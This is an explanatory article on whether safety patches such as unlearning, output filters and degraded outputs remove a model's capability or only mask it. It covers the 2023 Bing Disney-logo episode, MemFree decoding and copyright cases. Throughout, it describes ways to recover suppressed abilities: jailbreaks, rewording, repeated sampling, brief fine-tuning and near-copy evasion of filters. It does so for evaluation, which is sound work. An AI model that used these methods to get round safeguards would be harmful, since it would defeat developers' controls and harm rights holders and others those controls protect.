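# Degrading a model's output instead of refusing, and whether the capability is removed or only masked

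## What a degraded-output patch is, and how to tell removal from masking

AI developers forbid some outputs, such as instructions for making weapons, long passages of copyrighted text or a company's logo. The familiar safeguard is a refusal, which is an open statement by the model or the system around it that it will not do what the user asked. With a degraded-output patch, the system still answers, but it returns a corrupted, weakened or false version of what the user wanted, as Microsoft's image generator did in 2023 when it garbled the Disney logo. Such a patch may remove the model's ability to produce the forbidden output or only mask it, and the output alone rarely shows which.

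A user might ask a chatbot for a program that finds security flaws in other software, which the developer has forbidden it to write. If the chatbot refuses, the user knows it will not help. A garbled result is broken code that will not run. A plausible wrong result runs smoothly but reports flaws that do not exist. A quietly weaker result works but catches only the simplest flaws, while a program from the unpatched model would catch many more. A user who receives the wrong or weaker program may never find out that a rule applied, even if their purpose is legitimate.

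*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, lists several responses to detected misuse. The system can send a canned reply, have a language model rewrite the output without the harmful content, or pass the conversation to a weaker model. Switching to a weaker model would let the developer keep gathering data about malicious users, provided those users do not react to the switch.

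### Where a patch can sit

A language or image model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs resemble its training data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it usually changes the same weights. The model combines each request with the weights to compute a long series of intermediate values, called its internal states, and then computes the output from those.

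A developer can intervene anywhere along that path. The shallowest option is to put hidden instructions in the prompt. An output filter checks what the model has produced and blocks or alters it before the user sees it. A run-time change shifts the model's internal states as it computes but leaves the weights alone. A deeper option is to change the weights themselves, by fine-tuning or direct editing. Researchers call this unlearning when the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The deepest option is to leave the forbidden material out of the training data.

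Prompts, filters and run-time changes mask a capability without removing it. They leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the patch has the capability back at once. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes all such measures as external filters for this reason. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) adds that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still holds the information even if the model inside it does not. Some fine-tuning also only masks the capability. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) observes that LoRA, a popular shortcut, cannot erase what the original weights hold, because it freezes them and trains a small add-on instead.

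Changes to the weights and to the training data are the cases that need testing.

### Masking, removal and restoration cost

Masking stops a capability from showing in the output but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Removal changes the model so that restoring the capability to a stated level takes about as much effort, measured in data, training steps or computing, as teaching it to a model that never had it. This test comes from Shah and colleagues, who call it the gold standard for suppressing a capability.

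Bogen and colleagues make a related distinction between removing the effect of particular training data from a model and suppressing particular content in its outputs. Doing one doesn't guarantee the other. A suppressed output may still have its source in the weights, and a model retrained from scratch without certain data may still produce the unwanted output by generalizing from the data that remains. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. He appeared in its training data only in personal photographs, yet the model can still draw him. Removing data, as a privacy law might demand, therefore doesn't necessarily remove a capability.

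Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the two terms by the reference model each method aims to match. Let D be the full training data, S the forget set (the examples the developer gives to the unlearning method) and S_full every example in D of the behaviour in question. Untraining aims to match a model trained on D without S, while unlearning, in their stricter sense, aims to match one trained on D without S_full. If a developer untrains ten pictures of a logo and a thousand others remain, the model should still draw the logo. Removal of a capability should therefore be judged against a never-trained control, a comparable model trained on none of the forbidden material. Such a control does not always exist, even in principle. Edge detection, for example, arises from so many kinds of example that no natural subset of the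 data accounts for it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a definition of complete removal for single facts. The patched weights U(θ) should share no information with the answer Y, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has completely lost that fact, its weights should not predictably differ from what they would have been had the true date been 1949. Researchers have to estimate the shared information from the model's behavior under test.

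### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is to reword the question, translate it, mix it with a harmless one, or use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a safeguard). Yoon and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such changes frequently bring back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. If the content returns, the patch was probably masking it. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the prompts tested.

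A prompt composed by computer search can itself carry the answers, so high accuracy with such a prompt does not always show that the capability was only masked. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined one well-known attack that reached nearly 55 per cent on about 1,300 four-option questions. They calculated that encoding that many correct answers takes roughly 1,430 bits, and that the attack's 100-token prompt could hold about 1,500. They then optimized a prompt on a model they had deliberately overfitted to the test questions. When they put this prompt before the same questions, the ordinary base model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

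Sampling many times catches what a single answer conceals. A language model gives every possible next word or word-piece a probability. Most benchmarks take the likeliest one each time, whereas deployed chatbots usually draw at random according to the probabilities, so an answer that a patch has pushed into second place can still turn up in use. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score this as leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)], the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. They used questions about invented authors from a benchmark called TOFU:

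| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Patched with NPO, a common unlearning method | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Patched with RULE, the authors' own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained control reached 0.622 without ever having seen the answers, so only the gap of about 0.12 between that and NPO's 0.745 points to retained knowledge. RULE suppresses the answers so well that it does not resemble a model with no knowledge of the authors, which would guess right more often.

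A tester with access to the model's internals can also examine its internal states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the forbidden fact from those states. If a probe succeeds on the patched model and fails on a control, the information is still there. If it fails on the patched model, the information may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models patched with RMU, which scrambles internal states on hazardous subjects, yet jailbreaks still get the hazardous information out of those models.

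Internal states can also reveal a patch. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a patched model's states for "forgotten" questions clustered far from its states for similar questions it had never seen. If the model had really been ignorant of the answers, both sets of states would have been in the same place; it was still recognising the forbidden questions and responding with errors. Claims that a capability has been recovered need checking too. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small artificial networks trained to stop reporting one feature, requires a revived detector to distinguish inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Restoring a saved constant in the network passed that check in one set of cases. Flipping the suppressed score to a positive number made the output larger but failed on inputs without the feature.

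The most demanding test is relearning, in which the tester trains the patched model briefly and measures how fast the capability returns. In a 2024 experiment that Feng and colleagues recount, a model patched to forget hazardous biology scored 29.9 per cent on the subject. Training on five examples from the retain set, the material on which its performance was meant to stay the same, raised the score to 62.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 before the patch. Newer models show the same weakness. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) applied gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, to Qwen3-8B. Twenty-five steps of fine-tuning then raised its score from 38.9 to 61.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 for the original model. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4 per cent after 100 steps, compared with 64.5 under gradient ascent.

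If a model recovers quickly, the retraining may have uncovered what the patch had hidden, or it may have taught the material afresh. Deeb and Roger objected to using relearning time as a test for this reason, since without a baseline nobody can say whether 25 steps is few or many. They instead retrained models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others that nobody could infer from the first set. For knowledge that models had acquired in their original training, every unlearning method they tried left at least 88 per cent of the accuracy recoverable, as long as the patch had not badly damaged the model elsewhere.

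The researchers also checked the test. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them, so the knowledge was certain to survive. The model's score dropped to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored no higher than 31.2 per cent after the same kind of retraining.

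With some sets of questions, a model's accuracy can rise even when it has no knowledge to recover. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) therefore compares the patched model with one retrained without the forgotten material, after giving both the same additional training. If only the patched model recovers, the knowledge was still in its weights.

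Slow recovery is good evidence of removal, but not proof. Some methods are designed to obstruct fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger recovered the information from a model protected by one of them. They acknowledge that a patch that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass their test without removing any of the facts. Their method also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into independent parts.

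### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A model scores 72 per cent on four-option questions about a forbidden subject. Three developers each patch a copy. A tester then fine-tunes every copy, along with a never-trained control, and counts how many examples each needs to reach 70 per cent.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Examples needed to reach 70% | Share of the control's cost |
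|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 26% | 20,000 | 100% |
| Patch A | 27% | 50 | 0.25% |
| Patch B | 27% | 4,000 | 20% |
| Patch C | 27% | 18,000 | 90% |

The three patches have identical scores, within a point of the control, but the number of examples needed to restore the capability varies among them by a factor of 360. Patch A only masks the capability. Patch C comes close enough to the control to count as removal. Patch B destroys much of the capability, but restoring it still takes 16,000 fewer examples than the control needs, so it doesn't count as removal.

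The count of 50 examples proves nothing by itself either. If the control had needed only 60, because the subject is easy or because the examples give away the test answers, patch A would have needed 83 per cent as many examples as the control, and the comparison would no longer support the claim of masking. A lower score is also not always better. Blind guessing on four options gives 25 per cent, so a model that scored 5 per cent would be avoiding the right answers, which it could hardly do without some trace of what they are.

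The 70 per cent target is a choice, and another target could change the ratios. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which timed how quickly speech models regained a first language, calls its own accuracy threshold arbitrary. Researchers can also measure in computing instead of examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates how much computing an ordinary model would need to do as badly on the forbidden subject as a model trained on filtered data. If the ordinary model needs only a hundredth of the computing used to train the filtered model, filtering has set the model back a hundredfold on that subject. This measures how much capability is missing, not how much training it would take to restore it.

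Full comparisons of restoration cost are uncommon because the controls take so much compute to train. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining without the forget set is computationally infeasible for modern large language models, and evaluations use proxy scores instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did make the comparison, for a training method that localizes unwanted knowledge within the network, and its result depended partly on the choice of control. The model needed as many fine-tuning steps to regain the baseline as a control trained on strictly filtered data. When the researchers chose controls that matched the model in general knowledge, it recovered about as fast as one trained with a weak filter, though for roughly the first 100 steps it recovered more slowly than the strictly filtered control.

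How much it helps to make a capability harder to restore depends on who can train the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, and can undo patch A with 50 examples. A user who reaches the model only through a company's interface can reword questions and sample repeatedly, but can fine-tune only if the company offers it. Shah and colleagues therefore count making restoration even somewhat harder as a reduction in risk, especially for models whose weights stay private.

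## The Disney logo in Microsoft's image generator, 2023

Bing Image Creator is a Microsoft tool that generates pictures from written descriptions using OpenAI's DALL·E model. Over a few days in November 2023, it stopped accepting the word "Disney", then accepted it but drew the company's logo badly, and then drew the logo accurately again. Nobody outside Microsoft knows for certain what changed, but the evidence suggests that Microsoft changed the rules around the model rather than the model's weights.

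### What users and reporters saw

People had been using the tool to make fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May 2023, according to 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won’t Incur Disney’s Wrath*. The wider poster craze, which soon turned to offensive subjects, peaked in late September and October, according to PC Guide. The version that drew Microsoft's attention featured people's pets. Jeffrey's *Fake Disney posters prompt Microsoft to reprogram Bing Image Creator* dates it to early November on X, and influencers on other platforms soon told followers what to type.

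On Friday 17 November, in an article that Today in the Markets reposted, the Financial Times reported two changes that Microsoft did not announce. Microsoft first blocked the word "Disney", and anyone who typed it saw a notice that the prompt was against the tool's policies. It then allowed the word again, but the posters now carried a jumbled logo, with misspellings or a blurred font, that people could still recognise.

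A 404 Media reporter tried the tool the following Monday. At first it flagged the word "Disney". A prompt that described the studio without naming it produced a slightly blurry logo. A few minutes later the tool accepted a direct request for the logo and drew it perfectly every time. The word "Disney" alone then produced Donald Duck and other characters in front of the Magic Kingdom castle. The tool's behaviour changed several times while the reporter was writing the article.

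The motives are much less certain than the events. One person "familiar with Disney's approach" suggested to the Financial Times that Disney had reported concerns about its intellectual property, and Disney declined to comment. Jeffrey wrote that it was unclear whether Disney had contacted Microsoft. Cartoon Brew's *Disney Asked Microsoft To Prevent AI Users From Infringing Its Trademarks* treated the request as reported fact, as did the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations*, but neither added a second source for the complaint.

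The claim that Microsoft garbled the logo on purpose is also an inference. It began with Andrew White, a partner at an intellectual property law firm, who told the Financial Times he "would imagine" that trademark infringement was why the AI might be jumbling the logo. Boing Boing (2023) then stated as fact that the tool altered the logo to avoid infringement. But image models of that period often misspelled words without any deliberate intervention. Neither the Financial Times nor 404 Media published results for the same prompt before and after the change. The jumbled logos were on film posters, whereas 404 Media got its perfect ones by asking for the logo by itself, which may be easier to draw.

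### Which layer could have done it

In its only statement on the incident, Microsoft told the Financial Times that results might vary "as we continue to refine our safety systems", and that artists, celebrities and organisations could ask it to limit images associated with their names and brands. Microsoft did not explain how it made either change.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is the best guide to the possible mechanisms. It describes the safeguards around the model in ChatGPT, and Microsoft may have built Bing's differently.

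| Layer | What it does in OpenAI's system | What it would do to a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Keeps the most explicit pictures out of training | Leave the model less able to draw it |
| Refusals, input classifiers and blocklists | Stop a forbidden prompt | Produce an open refusal |
| Prompt rewriting | Replaces names and brands with generic descriptions | Produce an approximate or generic logo |
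| Classifier guidance | Steers a second attempt away from what a classifier detected | Produce a near miss |
| Output classifier | Blocks a finished picture | Produce no picture |

The first change, blocking the word "Disney", fits the second row. We know Microsoft had such a layer because a spokesperson discussed the tool's prompt blocking in a 404 Media article about historical figures.

Prompt rewriting is the most likely source of the jumbled logo. OpenAI mentions only two measures for trademarks, transforming some text inputs and refusing others, and concedes that it cannot anticipate every permutation. One of its examples changes a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. Willison (2023) published similar instructions for artists who had worked within the last hundred years. The system was to replace the artist's name with three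 adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. If Bing treated "Disney" this way, DALL·E would have drawn the logo from a description of a famous animation studio. 404 Media's own prompt without the name produced a slightly blurry logo much like those the Financial Times had described, but this is only circumstantial evidence.

Classifier guidance could have had a similar effect. When a classifier detects a forbidden feature in an image, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer the new image away from that feature during generation. OpenAI documents this only for sexually suggestive images, and nobody has reported its use on logos.

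OpenAI's tests on public figures give some idea of how often a user might receive a substitute instead of a refusal. OpenAI ran 500 prompts from early users that it had previously found likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent and the image system refused another 29.0 per cent. About 0.7 per cent produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5 per cent produced a picture without one. Some of those pictures may have been what the user wanted, since many of the prompts did not explicitly ask for a particular person, but the rest showed someone else instead.

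### What the logo's return can show

404 Media's reporter got perfect logos, so the model running behind the tool at that point could draw them. If the same model had been running all along, the earlier changes had only masked the capability, and restoring it took no extra data or training, only a wait of a few minutes. Masking is by far the most likely explanation because the reversal was so fast. A company can edit a blocklist or a rewriting instruction in minutes, but retraining an image model to lose a concept and then teaching it the concept again takes far longer.

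The test can't rule out that Microsoft served some requests from a version of DALL·E retrained to remove its ability to draw the logo, and others from the original. If the perfect logos came from the original, they aren't evidence of how thoroughly the retraining worked. The test also can't identify which layer around the model was responsible, because switching off any of them would have looked the same to a user.

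A tester would need the weights of the model that drew the jumbled logos to determine whether its ability to draw the Disney logo was removed or only masked. The tester would also need a control model that was never trained on Disney images. OpenAI kept the weights private, and the control would also be hard to build because Disney film stills, posters and logos are all over the web.

### Whether a garbled logo still infringes

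White told the Financial Times that reproducing the Disney logo is "clear trademark infringement". A misspelled copy is a harder case, and the most useful ruling on it concerns a different company. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered watermarks in pictures from Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Getty licenses stock photographs and prints its name or its iStock brand's name across the copies on its websites. Some of those copies were in the training data, and the model sometimes added a watermark to new pictures, often with mistakes. The mistakes were not deliberate, but the court still had to decide how distorted a mark must be before it stops infringing.

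The UK's Trade Marks Act 1994 gives an owner several grounds for a claim. Section 10(1) covers a sign identical to the registered mark, apart from differences too small for an average consumer to notice, on identical goods or services. Section 10(2) covers a similar sign on similar goods or services, if the public is likely to be confused about who supplied them or whether the companies are connected.

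Getty's clearest example from ordinary use was a picture of a Japanese temple garden with a watermark that read "imaiges". The judge decided that an average consumer would notice the extra letter, so the claim under section 10(1) failed. But the watermark infringed under section 10(2), because she found it highly similar to Getty's mark and likely to make a significant proportion of consumers think that Getty had supplied the picture or licensed its photographs to Stability. An iStock watermark on a picture of spaceships came out cleanly enough to infringe under both sections.

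Heavier distortion helps the developer. The judge reasoned that the more blurred or distorted a watermark is, the more likely consumers are to realise that Getty has no connection with the picture. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* quotes her as saying that a mere "splodge" is unlikely to support a claim, and Getty stopped relying on one very blurred example. Each watermark needs its own assessment, and she could not say how many infringing ones users in the UK had generated. Bing's jumbled logos, as the Financial Times described them, were closer to the misspelled "imaiges" than to a splodge.

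The comparison has limits. The judge rejected Stability's argument that users alone were responsible for the watermarks, partly because Stable Diffusion's users did not want them. Bing's users had asked for Disney-style posters and knew where the pictures came from, so they were unlikely to be confused. Other people who saw the posters online might have been, and UK law counts confusion that arises after a sale. Deliberate garbling might also weaken a developer's defence in one respect, because it shows that the developer has control over what the system draws. Microsoft and Disney are both based in the United States, where a court would apply American law and might weigh all of this differently.

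The trade mark findings have stood so far. On 16 December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge refused Stability permission to appeal against them. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* noted that Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. The judge did allow Getty to appeal on copyright, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that Getty wants the court to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK.

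Getty argues that Stable Diffusion is itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs, even though the model does not store them. If that argument succeeds, garbling the output will not be a defense, because the claim is about importing the trained model and distributing it in the country, regardless of what it generates.

### Newer models and the unbranding benchmark

A patch on a logo also doesn't stop a model from drawing the characters, as 404 Media's pictures of Donald Duck showed. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, said in late 2026 that he was "seriously considering" legal action after seeing AI pictures of his character in settings such as Oktoberfest. Benedict Collins then tried to generate the character with ChatGPT and Gemini for TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. Press tests like these show only what a product draws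 on a given day.

*From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, December 2025) presents a more systematic test. In the task, called unbranding, a model must draw an object faithfully but without its brand, for example a realistic sports shoe that nobody would take for a Nike. Removing the logo isn't enough, since people also recognise the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle or the front grille of a BMW.

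The benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands. Some name the brand and others only hint at it, as "German car" does for BMW. A second AI model, which can interpret pictures, labels each result with one of the 12 brands or "no brand". The Brand Presence Score is the share of pictures labeled with the brand the prompt was aimed at. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest model in the comparison, scored 0.49. Its successor SDXL scored 0.62 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.75, while two versions of FLUX.1, a rival model, scored 0.73 and 0.74. The score for Puma rose from 0.36 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.00 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

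In a separate check, the evaluator detected a brand in about 21 per cent of pictures that had none, so the scores may be somewhat too high. But the same evaluator judged every model, so its mistakes are less likely to explain the rise. Malarz and colleagues point out that the warped lettering of older models gave brands a weak, accidental protection, which is now disappearing. A jumbled logo would therefore be better evidence of a patch in a recent model than in 2023, when it could have been an ordinary failure of the model.

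They also retouched 99 generated pictures of BMWs to remove the round badge. The evaluator still identified every car as a BMW. A patch that garbled the badge perfectly would therefore have left the brand recognisable, at least to this evaluator.

To compare ways of removing brands, the benchmark combines two measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

U = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − B)

S is the similarity between the new picture and the original, ignoring the branding, and B is the Brand Presence Score. Instructing FLUX.1-dev to leave the brand out only reduced the share of pictures in which the evaluator recognised it from 74.7 to 73.2 per cent. One weight-changing method removed all branding from SDXL's pictures, but also all resemblance to the originals. It still earned a combined score of 50 per cent, because B and S were both zero. The best combined score, 66.95 per cent, came from another weight-changing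 method on SDXL, which cut recognition from 53.7 to 32.0 per cent and kept similarity at 65.9 per cent.

An unpatched model's pictures are identical to the originals, so if identical pictures get the maximum similarity score, SDXL would have scored about 73 per cent without a patch. By the same calculation, every method in the comparison scored lower than the unpatched model it was meant to improve.

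## Filters that stop a language model copying text word for word

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word, including private details and passages from copyrighted books. MemFree decoding prevents exact copies by forcing the model to use a different word whenever its first choice would complete a copied passage. Microsoft never explained how it garbled the Disney logo, but MemFree's inventors published its algorithm and tested it on models with public training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses MemFree to show that a model can still reveal its training text when it cannot copy any of it exactly.

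### How MemFree works

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software running the model picks each token using the model's probabilities and adds it to the text.

MemFree adds a check before each pick. It joins the candidate token to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting sequence in an index of the training data. If the sequence is there, MemFree sets the candidate's probability to zero and the software has to pick another token. For a text p, a candidate t and sequences of n tokens, the rule is:

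Pr(t | p) = 0 if the last n tokens of p + t are in the index

Suppose the training data contains the invented sentence "The old keeper lit the lamp before the storm reached the harbour." To keep the example short, each word is one token and n is four instead of ten. A user types "The old keeper", and the model has memorised the rest.

| Text so far | Model's first choice | Sequence it would complete | Result |
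|---|---|---|---|
| The old keeper | lit | The old keeper lit | Forbidden; the model writes "lighted" |
| The old keeper lighted | the | old keeper lighted the | Allowed |
| … lighted the lamp before | the | the lamp before the | Forbidden; the model writes "a" |
| … before a storm reached the | harbour | storm reached the harbour | Forbidden; the model writes "port" |

The user receives "The old keeper lighted the lamp before a storm reached the port." No four words in a row match the original, but anyone who knew the sentence would recognise it. If n were ten, changing only the tenth word would have been enough to avoid a match.

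GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a simpler filter in 2022. It withheld a suggestion if about 150 characters of it matched public code. MemFree still gives an answer, so it degrades the model's output instead of refusing.

The index has to be fast because the software checks it for every token. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a sequence is probably in a collection without storing the sequence itself. It never misses a sequence that has been entered, but it wrongly flags about 1 per cent of others. At that error rate, each entry takes about ten bits. The training data was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and the researchers entered only sequences that occur in it at least ten times, since models mostly memorise repeated text. This kept the index to 1.6 gigabytes, and 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds.

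### What the filter stopped and what it let through

The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave each model 50 tokens from a training passage and compared the next 50 it produced with the original. Without the filter, the largest model, with 6 billion weights, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With the filter, it reproduced four, all of which occur fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were missing from the index.

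The researchers measured near-copying with BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 by counting the runs of one to four words that they share. After reading examples, they decided to call a text memorised if it scored above 0.75. With MemFree, the average score was about 0.6 for every size of model, whereas without the filter it rose as the models got larger. MemFree therefore reduced near-copying as well, but the researchers also found memorised text in some outputs that scored less than 0.75.

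It is hard to know how much of the 0.6 comes from memory, because some text is easy to continue without having seen it, and the researchers did not run a control with a model that had never been trained on the text. In a random sample of filtered outputs that scored above 0.9, most were repetitive or lists of numbers.

Most 50-token outputs got past the filter with fewer than five changes, many of them trivial. "Wildlife" became "Wildife", and a capital letter became lowercase. One output reproduced the standard wording of a European food regulation with "claims" for "claim" and "lest" for "least". Copilot's filter also sometimes let through public code with different capitalization, different spacing or small errors.

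MemFree can also damage text that nobody would want to block. In a benchmark of summaries of US bills, 88.6 per cent of the reference summaries contained at least one forbidden sequence. One of these was "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". A model that had written the title up to the year would have to continue with something other than "1974", possibly the wrong year, and the user would not know why. The problem was worse in languages other than English, because GPT-Neo splits their words into more tokens and a common phrase can easily reach ten tokens.

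A developer can limit this damage to ordinary text by putting only the works it needs to protect on the filter's blocklist. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) found that the damage did not grow as the blocklist got longer. The paper treats this kind of blocklist as the default option for a company deploying a model.

### Why this is masking

Like other output filters, MemFree does not change the model's weights, and the model produces the 12,000 passages again when the filter is switched off. The model still gives the memorised word a high probability at each step, and the filter blocks that word only when it would complete a match. The near-copies are also evidence that the text is still in the model, because a model that had lost a passage could hardly return to its wording after each forced change.

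According to Bogen and colleagues, a filter would probably not satisfy a law that required a company to remove particular training data. Changing the weights, as researchers did when they tried to make a model unlearn a whole book series, would probably not be enough either without a guarantee that the data no longer affected the model.

### Measuring exact and approximate copying

A model with a filter that blocks exact matches will pass a test that looks for exact matches, regardless of what it has memorised. The fall from 12,000 copies to four therefore shows that the index works, but is no evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

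MemFree scored much lower in tests with broader measures of similarity. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on news articles until it had memorised them. They then compared several methods on eight measures, from exact matches to similarity of meaning. A method's score was the probability that it would beat another randomly chosen method on a given measure and article. MemFree scored 24.8 per cent, only slightly more than the 19.6 per cent for leaving the model as it was, while a simple instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text scored 54.1 per cent. MemFree did well on exact matches but let through near-copies with misspellings or extra spaces. It did not change the model's score on a general knowledge test, and it slowed the model by only 6 per cent.

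Exact-match tests also underestimate how much an unfiltered model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all the near-copies a model might produce:

P(near-copy) = Σ Pr(v | prefix), for every continuation v within ε edits of the original

One study counted text as a near-copy if it differed from the original by at most five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of continuing with the exact text and at least a 72 per cent chance of continuing with a near-copy. A test for exact matches would have missed at least four-fifths of the copying.

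Testing only for exact copies also underestimates memorisation across whole collections of text. The usual test checks whether a model's most likely output exactly matches the training text. By that measure, OLMo 2 32B, an open model, had memorised 0.61 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages from its training data. Counting near-copies and less likely outputs raised the figure to at least 2.57 per cent. Cooper and colleagues also ran the tests on Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended and found almost no matches, so chance does not explain the increase.

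Larger models had a bigger gap between tests for exact copies and tests that include near-copies. In Llama 2 7B, 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as memorised only when near-copies were included, compared with 1,606 in the 70B version. For about 80 per cent of those 1,606, the model had no chance of producing the exact text under the experiment's sampling rules, often because of a difference as small as a space beside a dash. A search for exact copies would miss those passages however many outputs were sampled.

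Researchers have since expanded the definition of memorisation to include near-copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) formalises this definition, crediting Ippolito and colleagues, and uses text from outside the training data to set the minimum score that counts as evidence of memorisation.

### Later filters

Newer filters are designed to catch more than exact copies. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, which indexes runs of 25 characters and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. This helps it find near-copies made up of short quotations, but it guarantees detection only for exact runs of at least 25 characters.

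*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reduces copying without looking for matches. It pairs the main model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method blends the two models' probabilities and limits how far the blend can move from the small model's. When the main model gives a word a probability close to 1 and the small model gives it a low one, the main model has probably memorised the passage, and the limit steers the output away from it.

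He and colleagues compared this method with MemFree on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They scored each method by how much of the gap in copying it closed between the main model and the small one:

Reduction = (copying by main model − copying with patch) ÷ (copying by main model − copying by small model)

The small model is a rough control for a model never trained on the text, though it differs from the main model in size and much else. The researchers paired three main models, including Llama 3.1 70B, with two small ones. MemFree reached a 75 per cent reduction in only one of the six pairings, even though the researchers tried sequences as short as three tokens. In that pairing, 37 per cent of the factual claims in MemFree's output were correct and its fluency score was 3.18 out of 5, compared with 53 per cent and 4.02 for Anchored Decoding. MemFree had almost no effect on speed, while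 Anchored Decoding made the model about 10 per cent slower. Both methods mask the model's ability to copy without removing it.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared patches at different depths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on five out-of-copyright novels until it had memorised them, then measured the average share of a passage that it copied in long, nearly exact stretches.

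| Patch | Share copied | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | |
| Output: subtract the scores of a second model trained on the novels | 19.2–20.3% | Almost no looping text |
| Internal states: detect likely copying before the model answers | 2.9% | Refused 84% of questions about events in the novels |
| Fine-tuning: train the model to prefer refusing over copying | 0.2% | Repetitive, looping text in 58% of answers to permitted questions |

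The output patch allowed the most copying and did the least damage. Fine-tuning almost ended the copying but did a lot of damage in this model, although only 10 to 14 per cent of answers looped in a repeat test on Mistral 7B. The fine-tuned model probably still held the novels, because the researchers trained it with a LoRA add-on, and removing the add-on would bring the copying back.

### Production models and the courts

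In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They found that all four could still produce long, nearly exact passages from copyrighted books despite their safeguards, though most experiments recovered no more than a tenth of the book. The study doesn't show whether the latest models can do the same.

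Exact copies may be rare in everyday use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That is about one per 830,000 chats, but OpenAI is defending itself against a copyright claim, and the count may leave out near-copies. It also doesn't measure how much text the model's weights hold. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

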